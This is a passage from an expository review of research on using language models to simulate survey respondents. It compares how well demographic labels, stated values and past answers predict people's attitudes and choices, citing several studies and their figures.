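A model can also reproduce differences between countries while barely predicting how individuals within them answer. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested a Qwen model on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within countries, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.027 with people's answers, while a regression on age, gender, education, income and political position typically reached 0.210. The model's correlation was negative on 11 questions, possibly because it misread some of the scales.

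### Correct averages for the wrong reasons

A model can predict the average answer correctly but be wrong about why people give it. In Brackwater, 70% of adults condemn moving a parent into a care home because they expect poor care. A model might predict the 70% correctly but attribute 50 percentage points to a duty to parents and only 20 to fear of neglect.

The error, which the model's first forecast would not have revealed, appears when the home is excellent and the parent wants to go. In Aldmoor, six in seven of those who objected out of duty still object, while in Brackwater only one in seven of those who feared neglect do. The model would therefore forecast that about 46% object (50 × 6/7 + 20 × 1/7), when the true figure is 10%.

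Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) devised a test for a similar problem in *Necessary for What?*. They gave 11 open-weight models eight earlier answers from each person, along with that person's demographic record, a randomly chosen person's record, or no record. They used two American surveys, including one from Pew Research Center on economic inequality.

Estimates for the whole sample improved about as much with a stranger's record as with the right one, but the improvement was less than one percentage point for the typical model. Records from the census worked about as well. For comparisons between groups, it mattered whose record the model was given. On the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 22.6% of the real differences between groups without a record, 41.8% with the right record and 11.6% with a stranger's.

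Even when a model predicts realistic differences between groups, those differences may come only from the labels in the prompts. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts. When the researchers shuffled the records, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between people whose prompts contained these two income levels, but by only 2 points between people who actually had them. Checking only whether the predicted income gap was realistic would not reveal this problem.

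The experiment concerns demographic records, but value personas need the same kind of check. Swapping personas among simulated Ghanaians would not change Abels and colleagues' forecast for Ghana, because the same personas would still be in the average. A better control would keep Ghana's name in the prompt but use the values of Swedes. If the forecast improved as much as it did with Ghanaians' values, the content of the values could not be the reason. That result seems unlikely, since value personas worked nearly as well without the country's name, but the control would settle the question.

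A model can predict individuals well and still simulate an unrealistic population. Park, Zou and colleagues' simulations had 87% of the spread of people's real answers when built from interviews and survey answers combined, compared with 70% when built from demographics. Simulations can also fail to reproduce relationships between answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated Americans built from demographics reproduced the finding that risk tolerance, knowledge of retirement planning and attention to the future each predict saving, but only those built from survey answers reproduced how the three factors combine.

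### New groups and moral cases outside surveys

Evidence on new groups is limited. Some of Jiang and colleagues' models predicted New Zealanders well without being trained on them, but New Zealanders are easy to predict. Abels and colleagues' method needs no training on a country's answers, but it still needs a survey of the country's values.

Outside surveys, the best comparison with demographics again comes from Park, Zou and colleagues, although they used broad records of people's lives and opinions instead of value profiles. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The extra information about people's opinions did not help predict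 how they would treat others in these games.

The participants also took part in five published experiments, some about moral judgment. In one, they read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by mistake. Simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects of such differences by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations based on interviews and survey answers exaggerated them by 4.9.

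In another experiment, people said whether they would harm a stranger for money. The stranger was described either only as a man or with a name and personal details. The description made almost no difference to the participants (0.04 standard deviations). Simulated participants based on demographics were 0.23 standard deviations more willing to harm the stranger when he was described only as a man, while those based on survey answers were 0.16 less willing. When the simulations also used interviews, the description had no significant effect, as among the real participants. Five experiments are too few to show how well this generalizes.

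### The case for stated values

A label such as a person's religion may lead a model to rely on a stereotype, which a stated value can contradict. In Wang, Shan and Ku's data, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. When the prompt included people's religion, seven of the 11 models predicted the opposite. A statement that people should provide for their own old age would make this mistake much less likely. Models were least accurate about differences by religion and ethnic origin, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive.

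People can also state their values directly, as those who supplied Poole and Jahanbakhsh's profiles did, and can check and edit the resulting profile. Editing does not help with a demographic label that is accurate but misleading. A statement such as "children must care for their parents" may also be useful for a group little covered in a model's training data, since it doesn't rely on the group's name to convey the belief.

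So far, however, direct statements have a weak record. Yao and colleagues could hardly predict people's priorities in particular situations from a general values questionnaire. Park, Zou and colleagues also asked participants to describe themselves in a short paragraph. Predictions from these paragraphs were 59.7% accurate, about the same as the 60.4% from demographics. The instructions asked for background, personality and demographic details, so a paragraph about values might do better. Still, it isn't safe to assume that people's own words will improve predictions.

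### The case for labels and past answers

Much of the evidence against labels reflects how language models use them. On the General Social Survey, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that none of four language models did better than looking up the usual answer among people with the same demographics, which was right 58.9% of the time. A logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. Wang, Shan and Ku also fitted regressions to the same demographic records and earlier answers that their language models received. On the Pew survey, the regressions reproduced 77% of the differences between groups in attitudes, compared with 22% for the typical language model. For differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, the figures were 92% and 76%.

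Like the lookup in Jiang and colleagues' study, though, these regressions cannot predict answers to a question nobody has asked, which is where stated values would be most useful.

The argument for using raw past answers is that turning them into a profile can lose information or introduce a model's mistakes. The loss was small when Park, Zou and colleagues replaced interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, as accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The loss was much larger in Li and colleagues' study of harmful requests.

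Raw answers also work well without a language model. In Park, Zou and colleagues' study, a standard method based on decision trees correctly predicted 72.6% of participants' answers from their demographics and other survey answers. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also given their interviews, did almost the same, at 72.8%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so even a perfect account of their values would probably not improve predictions much on this survey. Accuracy can still exceed the rate at which people repeat their answers. Someone who gives one answer nine times out of ten, and another the tenth time, will repeat their answer 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time.
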